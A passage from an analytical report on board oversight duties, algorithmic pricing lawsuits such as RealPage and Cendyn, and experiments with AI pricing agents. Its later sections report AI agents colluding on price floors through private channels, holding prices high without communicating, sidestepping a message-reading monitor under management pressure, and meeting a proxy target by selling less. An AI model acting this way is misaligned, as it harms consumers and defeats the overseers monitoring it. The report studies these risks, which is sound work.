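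An AI agent told only to maximise expected profit would make this calculation, treating the fine as a cost. Directors who knowingly approved such an instruction would have a poor defence. But if directors did not know what the agent was doing, they would not be breaking this rule, and shareholders would have to rely on the duty of oversight.

### The settlement and the criminal case

Boeing's directors settled the shareholders' suit for $237.5 million, which the legal publisher JD Supra called "staggering". The settlement also required Boeing to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety and to create an ombudsman's office for staff who raised concerns. Insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing because the legal claim belonged to the company. None of it was for the families of the dead. The duty of oversight protects the company's value, and it helps outsiders only to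 the extent that harming them also hurts the company.

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States for deceiving the FAA, but brought no charge for the deaths themselves. On the same day they agreed to defer the prosecution in a deal worth $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury later acquitted the only employee charged, a former technical pilot. In May 2024, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal, partly because of its process for choosing an independent monitor.

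The next agreement, in May 2025, required neither a guilty plea nor an independent monitor. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he found the families' objections compelling but also found that the prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons.

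Families of the victims appealed and lost. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already released prosecutors from it. The court also held that prosecutors had sufficiently consulted the families by video call about the 2025 agreement, and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In 2023 the same court had rejected the families' challenge as premature. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that it was now apparently too late. In May, Curley reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) that the court had also refused to rehear the case.

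A deferred prosecution works as a threat only if breaking the agreement makes the company worse off. Boeing broke its agreement and paid more, but it avoided a conviction and an outside monitor. Wells Fargo could not escape the Federal Reserve's cap on its growth in the same way.

### Does a duty that courts rarely enforce change anything?

Critics of the duty of oversight point out that directors breach it only by acting in bad faith. A board can hold a few badly prepared meetings on a danger, learn little from them and still avoid liability. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the decision in a series that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety, so even the successful claims came after the damage. In August 2026, the Court of Chancery dismissed a similar suit against Boeing's directors over safety and manufacturing problems before a panel blew out of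 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

Defenders reply that the duty works mainly through the advice boards receive. Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) told boards to check that their committees' charters and internal reports matched the business's main risks. The law firm Weil gave similar advice in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), adding that for litigation it might be even more important to document these efforts in a form shareholders could inspect.

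This is decent evidence that lawyers changed what they told boards to ask for. It is weaker evidence of safer products, and Weil's remark about documents suggests why, since a board can document a danger thoroughly without reducing it. Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety in August 2019, more than four years before the panel blew out and prosecutors found the company's compliance programme inadequate. A board needs reports in order to act, but it may still fail to act on them, or may receive the wrong ones.

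### Does the duty reach a company's AI systems?

None of these decisions concerned an AI system, so they apply to AI only by analogy. Boeing is the closest case, because software took control from the pilots and the directors never asked how it might fail. The reasoning did not depend on whether the dangerous part was software or hardware, and there is a strong argument that boards must also monitor AI when a company's safety or legal compliance depends on it.

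The duty has limits. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee losses on risky mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is different from failing to watch for unlawful conduct. In 2022 it dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a company whose software hackers had used to break into customers' networks. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees that did not report to it on the subject for about two years. The judge thought this was a poor system but not bad faith, and noted that the hackers, rather than the company, had broken the law.

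So an AI agent that loses money on bad trades would probably not expose directors to an oversight claim, but one that rejects loan applicants because of their race might. Directors are also more exposed when the system is central to the business. An AI system that decides most of a bank's loans is about as central as food safety was to Blue Bell, while a tool that summarises meetings is unlikely to be central enough.

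If we work backwards from what Boeing's board lacked, the directors of such a bank would need something like this:

- A committee whose charter covers the lending system and which discusses it on a fixed schedule.
- A named officer who answers for the system and can say what it may do without human approval.
- Figures that the board has chosen in advance, such as approval rates by race and neighbourhood, complaints, and decisions that staff reversed. Managers could otherwise select the flattering ones.
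- A rule that serious incidents go to the directors within days, and a way for staff to report them without going through their managers.
- Minutes that record what the directors asked and what changed afterwards.

These reports would be only as good as the technical monitoring behind them.

Strine, who has since left the bench, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that directors should be able to answer the question "how does this company use AI to make money?" In his example, a bank's staff would show directors the lending system at work, as both loan officers and customers see it. He thinks directors often stay silent to hide their confusion. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, managers claimed to have protected the firm against a fall in its share price through entities funded with Enron's own shares. The protection would have failed just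 when Enron needed it, and a director who insisted on a plain explanation would probably have noticed.

Strine thinks AI makes such silence more likely because it is complex and most directors are no longer active managers. The average independent director of a large American company is 63. Strine recommends a committee built around the company's industry, since audit committees are already busy and their members are chosen for financial expertise. He also wants boards to replace members who cannot learn the technology, listen to employees who object to how the company uses it, and make clear that obeying the law comes before profit. He would at first make the company liable for harm to outsiders even without proof of fault.

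In *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the finance professor Wei Jiang argues that fiduciary duties and incentive pay assume an agent with motives, which an AI system doesn't have in the usual sense. For example, a system that buys back a company's shares might settle on a pattern of trades that looks like insider trading simply because the pattern is profitable. She recommends that developers document the system's reward function, constraints and training environment, and that firms test it under unusual conditions, as banks stress-test their balance sheets.

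Jiang does not discuss the duty of oversight, but much of her objection does not apply to it, because the duty falls on directors and officers, who still have motives and can still act in bad faith. Her documents would also give a board something specific to ask for. The harder problem is that the law requires little. Strine's proposals describe a good board, but a court asks only whether the directors made a good-faith effort. A board could ignore most of his advice, hold one confused discussion of AI a year, and probably avoid liability under *Stone*.

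Strine also suggests that boards use AI to detect problems. An AI system might have detected that opioid sales were growing much faster than the medical conditions that justified prescribing them. This could help a board that otherwise hears only what managers choose to tell it. But in So's experiment, a single paragraph about profitability made AI models less likely to recommend alerting the board to a danger. Directors who rely on an AI agent for warnings should therefore find out what its instructions are and who wrote them.

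## Pricing software in apartments, hotels and petrol stations

Wells Fargo and Boeing both lost money through their own failures, which eventually gave shareholders and directors reason to act. When software raises rents or room rates, the firm earns more and its customers bear the cost, so its shareholders and directors have no such reason. Restraint has to come mainly from competition law, which usually requires proof that rivals agreed on their prices. That is hard to establish when they all get price recommendations from the same program, and harder still when each has its own program that reacts to the others.

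Firms buy pricing software to earn more, so profit is its goal too. It is less clear whether the software pursues profit further than leasing managers and hotel staff would have, or only helps firms that already wanted higher prices to raise them together.

### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier of rent-setting software to American landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with the company, describes how two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, worked:

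1. The software collected data from the programs in which landlords keep their records. The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and forecasts of occupancy. A competing landlord would not normally see any of this.
2. RealPage trained models on landlords' private data. In AI Revenue Management, one model predicts the chance that a prospective tenant will apply for a flat in a given building. Two others predict the chance that a current tenant will renew, one before the landlord has approved a new rent and one after.
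3. For each building, the software used forecasts of supply and demand, the landlord's own records and competitors' private data. It recommended a rent for each floor plan, meaning a type of flat, and produced prices for individual units.
4. Rules called "guardrails" could override the model's result.
5. The landlord accepted or rejected the recommendation, or let an auto-accept feature adopt it.

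The government alleged that the guardrails tended to push rents above the competitive level. The software used competitors' data to calculate a price floor and ceiling. Its recommendations could exceed the ceiling but not fall below the floor. Suppose the floor was $1,800 and the ceiling $2,200. If the model predicted weak demand and suggested $1,700, the landlord would still see $1,800, but if it suggested $2,300, the landlord could see $2,300. People wrote these rules, so this part of the upward pressure did not come from anything the models had learned.

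In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, and in January 2025 they added six property management companies as defendants. They alleged that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their prices. According to the complaint, competing landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings for users of the software. The plaintiffs also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, arguing that a supplier without a similar pool of private data could not compete.

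RealPage settled in November 2025, before a trial could test these allegations. The proposed terms deal with the software in unusual detail:

| Feature | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Competitors' private data in recommendations | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions |
| Private data in training | At least 12 months old, and not from active leases |
| Local detail in models | No finer than a state in the existing models, or the whole nation in new ones that use private data |
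| Price floor and ceiling | Equally flexible in both directions, within limits the landlord sets |
| Auto-accept | Each landlord chooses its own settings |
| Contact between landlords | No surveys of competitors' private data, and no talk of pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings |

RealPage must also let landlords reject its recommendations freely and may not reward them for accepting. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The government can extend that period by up to 18 months and may inspect the software's code. The judgment would last seven years, but could end after four if the government decides it is no longer needed.

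Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing under the settlement, which a judge still had to approve. Three large landlords also settled, according to Weld's *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit*. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* notes that lawsuits by state attorneys general and a class action in Tennessee continued.

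Critics quoted by Common Dreams called the settlement a sham, arguing that fixing prices with public data is still fixing prices. Landlords who run the same model on the same advertised rents may indeed still move their prices together. But advertised rents don't show how many flats a competitor has failed to let or what its tenants agreed to pay, so the restrictions make it harder to coordinate closely. The rule on floors and ceilings may matter as much as the rules on data, because limits that restrict rent cuts more than rent increases can push rents up whatever data the software uses.

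### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against price-fixing since 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts take this to require some form of agreement. Two hotel managers who settle their rates over the telephone break the law, even if they don't always charge what they agreed, but they don't break it if they only watch each other's rates and separately decide that a price war would be a mistake.

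In the second case, which economists call tacit collusion, rivals keep prices high by reacting to one another, without any agreement or communication. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and pay €1.40 for a litre (the numbers are invented for illustration). At €1.55, each sells 900 litres an hour and earns €135. If one cuts its price to €1.53, it sells 1,700 litres an hour and earns €221, an extra €86, until the other matches it. Then each sells 910 litres an hour and earns about €118. If the rival's manager takes ten hours to respond, the station that cut its price gains €860 before it starts to lose €17 an hour compared with the old price. Software that responds in five minutes reduces the gain to about €7, which the station loses again within half an hour, so the high price can last without either station agreeing to keep it.

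Courts leave such behaviour alone because a firm can hardly set a sensible price while ignoring its rivals, and price cuts are reactions to rivals too. So people who sue over parallel prices must offer further evidence, which American lawyers call "plus factors". In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotels in Atlantic City, Judge McKee lists three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

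When rivals share a pricing program, plaintiffs can at least point to something that connects them. Lawyers call the software company the hub of a wheel and its customers the spokes. To prove that the customers fixed prices, a plaintiff must also show a rim, meaning an agreement among the customers. Two petrol stations that each use their own program don't even have a hub. Each program may learn that undercutting the other station is unprofitable, perhaps without anyone at either firm knowing. Laboratory experiments have tested whether this happens. Where it does, Section 1 may not apply.

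Better software may make it harder for firms to keep prices high through tacit collusion. The Third Circuit cites work by the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasts increase firms' temptation to undercut rivals when customers are likely to pay a lot.

### Two courts and one hotel program

Cendyn, a technology company, licenses a program called GuestRev that recommends hotel room rates at least once a day. Hotels can put it on "autopilot", which sends its prices straight to their booking systems. With that setting, it is close to an AI agent in the sense this report uses. Guests sued Cendyn and groups of hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, and in both cities they cited Cendyn's own figure that hotels accept its recommendations 90% of the time.

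The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the Las Vegas guests in August 2025 in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025). By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences for Cendyn's software had together raised prices. Bea, writing for the court, answered that a licence required a hotel to pay for the software but left it free to set its own prices. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels how much their guests like to sleep late. Each hotel might then start charging for late check-out, but the hotels would still be competing.

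The guests had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' private data or used one hotel's data to advise another. Bea noted that his analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information among its customers. He also left open what would happen if a firm bound itself to follow a third party's prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

In July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived the Atlantic City case. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let claims of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. These guests had kept the claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and they alleged a good deal more:

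- Cendyn's program combined current, private data from competing hotels to recommend rates, and each hotel knew that the others were supplying such data.
- Cendyn told hotels to override a rate only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and scored them on how often they did so.
- A Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.
- Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%.

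The lower court wanted more detail about how the software used the data. The Third Circuit said that guests could not explain a company's secret software before they had a chance to demand its documents. McKee borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. Under that test, if "a guy named Bob" may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either.

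The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. Bea did not decide whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with one another, because the guests had abandoned that claim, and McKee decided only that the Atlantic City allegations were plausible. Neither judge thought a hotel was safe from liability merely because it could reject the recommendations. Bea cited car dealers who broke the law by agreeing on a price list that bound none of them. If the Atlantic City guests can prove that private data was pooled, that will be the decisive fact.

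One part of McKee's reasoning is doubtful. Casino hotels traditionally rent rooms cheaply because guests then gamble, so he thought a hotel with falling occupancy would normally cut its rates. The court could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' failure to do so. But the Third Circuit cites industry reports in which casinos' share of total revenue fell from about 72% in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. Higher room rates would have produced part of that change. Still, if hotels had begun to treat rooms as a business in their own right, each might have raised its rates without relying on the others.

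### What happened to prices when firms adopted the software

Court cases tend to involve markets where someone already suspects collusion. Economists have looked for the effects of pricing software across whole industries, but they rarely know which firms use it or why they chose it.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Advanced pricing software became widely available around 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that bought it. The economists therefore inferred adoption from abrupt, simultaneous changes in a station's pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Since a station might adopt software because its market was changing, they used adoption across its brand to predict whether it would adopt.

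Profit margins rose at petrol stations that adopted pricing software and had competitors nearby, but not at adopters with a local monopoly. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. In an earlier version of the study, from 2020, the average increase was 9%, and it was 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted. Margins in those markets took about a year to start rising, which is consistent with the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other.

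The monopoly result is the most informative because software that raised margins only by predicting demand better should also have benefited stations without competitors. But the method could misclassify some other change in a brand's pricing policy as new software. Prices can also rise without learned collusion if fast software matches every cut, as in the two-station example above, because rivals then see no point in cutting.

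*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, is the main study of American rents. It combines data on which property managers had adopted pricing software with data on apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. In buildings with the software, rents rose more in good times and fell more in bad times than in other buildings in the same market, which suggests that the software helped landlords respond to demand. But rents were also higher where more landlords used it. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated what each landlord would have charged if it cared only about its own profit, and found that coordination fitted the actual rents better. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the markup on each affected flat.

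That estimate depends on the study's model of how readily tenants move when rents rise. If tenants are less willing to move than the model assumes, landlords could profitably charge high rents without coordinating. Software may also have spread fastest in cities where demand was growing for other reasons, or led managers who had been undercharging to raise rents. The study is more relevant to RealPage than the petrol study is, but its evidence of collusion is less direct.

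Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the whole American economy in *The rise of AI pricing*. They searched online job advertisements from 2010 to early 2024 for posts that required AI skills and mentioned pricing, and found 24,461 among about 2.7 million pricing jobs. They then matched the employers to the accounts of listed companies. Between 2010 and 2023, a firm's markup (sales relative to the cost of goods sold) grew by an extra 0.259% for each percentage point rise in AI jobs as a share of its pricing jobs.

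A firm that went from no AI pricing jobs to 10% would thus have increased its markup by about 2.6% more than otherwise. The estimate was statistically significant only after Adams and colleagues controlled for firms' initial characteristics, such as size and productivity. Even then, their standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.02% to 0.50% for each percentage point increase in AI pricing jobs.

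This result could have arisen without collusion. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI pricing, and they may have been gaining market power anyway. Adams and colleagues explain their findings with a model of a single monopolist, which has no competitors to collude with, using AI to learn what different customers will pay. Job advertisements also do not identify firms that buy their software from a supplier. A landlord could follow RealPage's recommendations for years without advertising for anyone with AI skills, so the study does not test the effects of shared pricing software.

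### New rules on pricing algorithms

California and New York changed their competition laws in 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The law forbids firms to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce anyone into adopting its recommendations. It also makes lawsuits easier to begin, because plaintiffs need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

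New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes. It targets software that collects information from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. Suppliers may not knowingly or recklessly use such software to help landlords avoid competing. The law also applies to landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on the software's recommendations.

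Both laws respond to the RealPage pattern, in which competitors share a program or supply it with data. They would do little about two petrol stations whose separate programs had learned to avoid a price war.

Article 102 of the European Union's main treaty might apply to firms that coordinate without an agreement. It forbids firms to abuse a dominant position, which several firms can hold together even if they have agreed nothing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted in September, set out four factors that an authority examines when it suspects tacit coordination. The firms must be able to reach a common understanding of how to coordinate, and to see whether the others are following it. They must also expect that a firm would gain nothing by departing from it, and neither outside competitors nor customers may be strong enough to defeat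 the arrangement.

Regulators have mostly expected these conditions in simple, stable markets with a few similar firms. The European Commission now says that algorithms may help dissimilar firms coordinate and may make rivals' conduct easier to observe, which may lead to more findings of collective dominance. It acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the final guidelines expand the chapter on collective dominance, particularly on tacit collusion.

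This route is promising but narrow, because a dominant position is lawful until the firms abuse it. The guidelines mainly concern abuses that shut out competitors, whereas petrol stations that keep prices high may shut out nobody. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Article 102* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, called an earlier draft's treatment of the subject a category mistake for this reason. However, the European Commission says its approach to dominance also applies to excessive prices. An authority could therefore find several firms collectively dominant and then challenge their prices as unfair, but it would have to show that the prices were excessive, not just high.

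### Amplification or coordination?

The landlords and hotels wanted profit before they bought any software. The government alleged that RealPage's customers knew the product aligned their prices, and both RealPage and its customers repeated a version of "a rising tide lifts all ships". If the allegation is true, the software did roughly what its buyers wanted. It mostly coordinated firms that were already seeking profit, though across far more buildings than their managers could have handled by telephone.

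The hotels provide better evidence of amplification. The Las Vegas guests complained that Cendyn's software had moved hotels from filling rooms to maximising profit, even when that left more rooms empty. Bea replied that economists assume firms maximise profit anyway. That is probably right as a matter of law, but if the guests were correct, the software maximised profit more strictly than hotel staff had. The 90% acceptance rate fits this account, but the figure comes from Cendyn's marketing, and staff might also accept recommendations because the forecasts are good.

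If a hotel would profit from the software's higher rate even when its rivals ignored the software, then the software has only amplified the hotel's ability to pursue its own profit. If the hotel would profit only when its rivals charged the higher rate too, the gain depends on coordination. Neither hotel case has produced evidence on this. The petrol study comes closest. It found that margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations adopted the software, which suggests coordination, whether or not anyone intended it.

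The checks inside these firms were weak. Hotel staff could override a rate, but Cendyn allegedly discouraged them from doing so and tracked how often they did. The tenants and guests who paid more were outside the firm and could not see how the software had arrived at the price. Lawsuits were a stronger check. Pricing software is also easier to test than a conspiracy between people, because investigators with access to the code and data can run the program again without the competitors' private figures and see how far the recommended rent falls.

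## Experiments with AI agents that set prices

Studies of real markets always leave room for other explanations, because nobody can observe what rents or petrol prices would have been without pricing software. In a simulated market, researchers write the demand formula themselves and can calculate exactly what competitors, or a monopolist, would charge. They also choose each agent's instructions and can rerun the simulation with one thing changed. In these experiments, AI agents told only to maximise profit have often kept prices well above the competitive level without communicating. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model, the wording of its instructions and who else is selling.

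### The pricing game and the profit index

Most of the experiments borrow their market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each seller has one product, which costs 1 to supply. In every period all the sellers set prices simultaneously, customers choose, and each seller then sees everyone's prices and its own sales. Seller i's share of the customers is

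qᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + … + xₙ + 1), where xᵢ = exp(4(2 − pᵢ)),

and its profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. A seller that cuts its price gains customers but does not win all of them, because the products differ slightly. The 1 in the denominator represents people who buy nothing, and their share grows when every seller charges more.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, works out the main outcomes for four sellers:

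| Situation | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.33 | 0.08 |
| Joint monopoly | 2.05 | 0.20 |
| One seller undercuts the other three | 1.50 against 2.05 | 0.34 for the undercutter, 0.08 for each of the others |

At the competitive price, no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, the four together earn as much as they can. Researchers place a market between these two points with a profit index,

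Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. If the four sellers earn 0.14 each, Δ is 0.06/0.12, or 0.5.

The index can be low even when prices are high. If all four sellers charged 3.00, most customers would buy nothing, each seller would earn only about 0.03, and Δ would be about −0.4. Customers would be worse off than under a monopoly, so it is important to look at prices as well as the index.

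### When a threat of retaliation is enough

A seller earning 0.20 at the monopoly price could earn 0.34 by undercutting the others. If everyone expects a single price cut to return all the sellers to competition for good, the undercutter earns 0.34 once and 0.08 in every later period, instead of 0.20 throughout.

Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping the high price is worth 0.20/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 0.34 + 0.08δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price is at least as good when

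δ ≥ (undercutting profit − shared profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit) = (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54.

The most profitable cut is to about 1.60 rather than 1.50. It earns 0.355 and raises the threshold to 0.56. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this condition for two sellers. Both must satisfy it, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement.

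Most firms are patient enough. If software sets a new price every day and the firm discounts future profit at 5% a year, δ is about 0.9999. The expectation of retaliation is harder to establish. Each seller has to notice the others' price cuts and believe that they will notice and respond to its own. Managers in a cartel can establish this expectation by talking to each other, but those conversations are also how they get caught.

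### Programs that learned by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested programs that used Q-learning. Each program kept a table with a score for every price it might charge after every combination of recent prices. It usually charged the price with the best score, sometimes tried one at random, and adjusted one score after each period. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate.

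The pricing programs' prices settled somewhat below the monopoly level and far above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Adding sellers reduced the collusion, but a good deal remained with three or four sellers.

The punishments matter because Calvano and colleagues do not accept high prices alone as proof of collusion. In earlier experiments, programs had restricted output even when they had no memory of past periods and so could not have punished anyone. They had probably failed to learn what was most profitable. Lee's survey of later work shows that economists still disagree about how much of the Q-learning result has a similar cause, such as programs that stop experimenting too early.

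Q-learning is also impractical. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, although their prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change an hour, 200,000 periods would take almost 23 years. According to *Sticky Collusion* (2026), the programs' cooperation is fragile when a new rival appears, because each program has adapted to the partner it trained with. Unlike these programs, an LLM does not have to learn pricing from scratch.

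### Language models with instructions to maximise profit

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had LLMs set prices in the two-seller version of this market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. In their August 2026 revision, they also test a much newer model.

The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it was the only seller. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three trials, objecting that its advice might "take advantage of consumers". In each of 300 periods, GPT-4 received its unit cost, up to 100 periods of market history, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period, which served as its memory. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority. They did not give the demand formula, reveal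 that its rival was a machine, or mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed by a few lines. One, here called the profit prompt, repeated that the agent should avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The other, the sales prompt, encouraged bolder experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

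Over 21 runs with each prompt, both produced supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the level independent competition would produce. With the profit prompt, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. With the sales prompt, the average price was 1.69, and the profits imply a Δ of about 0.55. The sales prompt gave the model no new information. Agents with the profit prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more. A firm could choose either prompt without suspecting that the choice affected what its customers paid.

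Agents with the profit prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. But an LLM's stated reasons are not always the cause of its actions, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the text affected prices. They rewound each game to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", erased its insights, and compared its next price with the original one. Across 3,024 of these replacements, the price rose by an average of 0.039. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, the price fell by an average of 0.038. They erased the insights in both cases, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

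This is good evidence that the plans influence the prices. But the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Fear of price wars is probably a modest part of the explanation, though a small effect in every period could add up.

Another prompt told GPT-4 that profit now is always better than profit later, which in theory should weaken the threat of retaliation. The prompt hardly affected prices, which averaged 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than they did with the sales prompt. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future at all, even to play it down, made the model consider it more.

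In February 2026 they repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19. Competition would give a profit of 22.29 and monopoly 33.75, so Δ was about 0.43. The newer model still kept prices high, but it earned less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, so better reasoning evidently does not always bring sellers closer to monopoly profits.

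### Private channels, oversight and pressure

The agents in the experiments above could influence one another only through prices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs played a similar pricing game, sometimes with a private channel. When they had the channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. Each agent's goal was simply its own profit. Human managers who made such an agreement could go to prison, so this is one of the clearer cases of an AI system pursuing profit by worse means than its instructions called for.

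Without the channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it reports no price levels or profits for the game, and sellers of identical goods would also match prices under fierce competition. The matching is therefore much weaker evidence of collusion than the price floors.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, gave buyers more power. Five LLM sellers and five LLM buyers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Sellers posted asking prices, buyers posted bids, and whenever a bid met or exceeded an asking price, a trade took place midway between the two. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and in most conditions could message one another.

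In the oversight condition, the prompt included a warning that the exchange was monitoring sellers' messages and could revoke their licences for collusion. Another LLM scored the messages, and after a top score all sellers were limited to five-character messages. In the pressure condition, the chief executive told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and would decommission any agent that did not maintain healthy margins.

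| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages with oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages with pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could message each other coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but the buyers often refused to pay them. The average trade price was barely above the competitive level, and total profit was lower than without messages, although the statistical ranges for profit overlap. Sellers who try to collude may therefore fail, especially when customers can bargain or wait.

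Oversight brought prices down, but it had almost no effect once the chief executive applied pressure. One possible reason is that the overseer read only messages, so sellers could hold out for high prices without discussing them. The pressure did not clearly help the firms either. Judging from the figures, there were roughly 23 trades per session with pressure and about 43 without it. The chief executive had set a proxy target, price per completed trade, and the agents met it by selling less. Agrawal and colleagues used models from early 2025, and newer ones may weigh a threat from management against a regulator's warning differently.

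### When sellers differ

Competitors in a real market will often use different models, data and instructions. Keppo and colleagues used a small open model from DeepSeek to test how much such differences matter. When both sellers were told to value future profit highly (δ = 0.95), prices settled at 1.80, 22% above the competitive level. When one seller was told to consider only current profit, prices were 10% above that level. When both were told to value future profit highly but one could not see its rival's past prices, prices were 7% above it.

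The retaliation condition helps explain the result on data. If a rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (U − S) / (U − S + ρ(S − C)),

where U, S and C are the undercutting, shared and competitive profits. With the profits from the four-seller example, the threshold is 0.54 if the rival always notices, 0.70 if it notices half the time, and 0.92 if it notices one cut in ten. Keppo and colleagues see this as support for restricting competitors' data, as the RealPage settlement does. The comparison is loose, because their uninformed seller could not see any of its rival's prices, while landlords can still read each other's advertised rents.

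They also report that collusion breaks down as sellers are added, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. These percentages are too low, because they measure every market against the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers would compete prices down further. The demand formula gives the right benchmark for each market:

| Sellers | Final price | Competitive price for that number | Rise |
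|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

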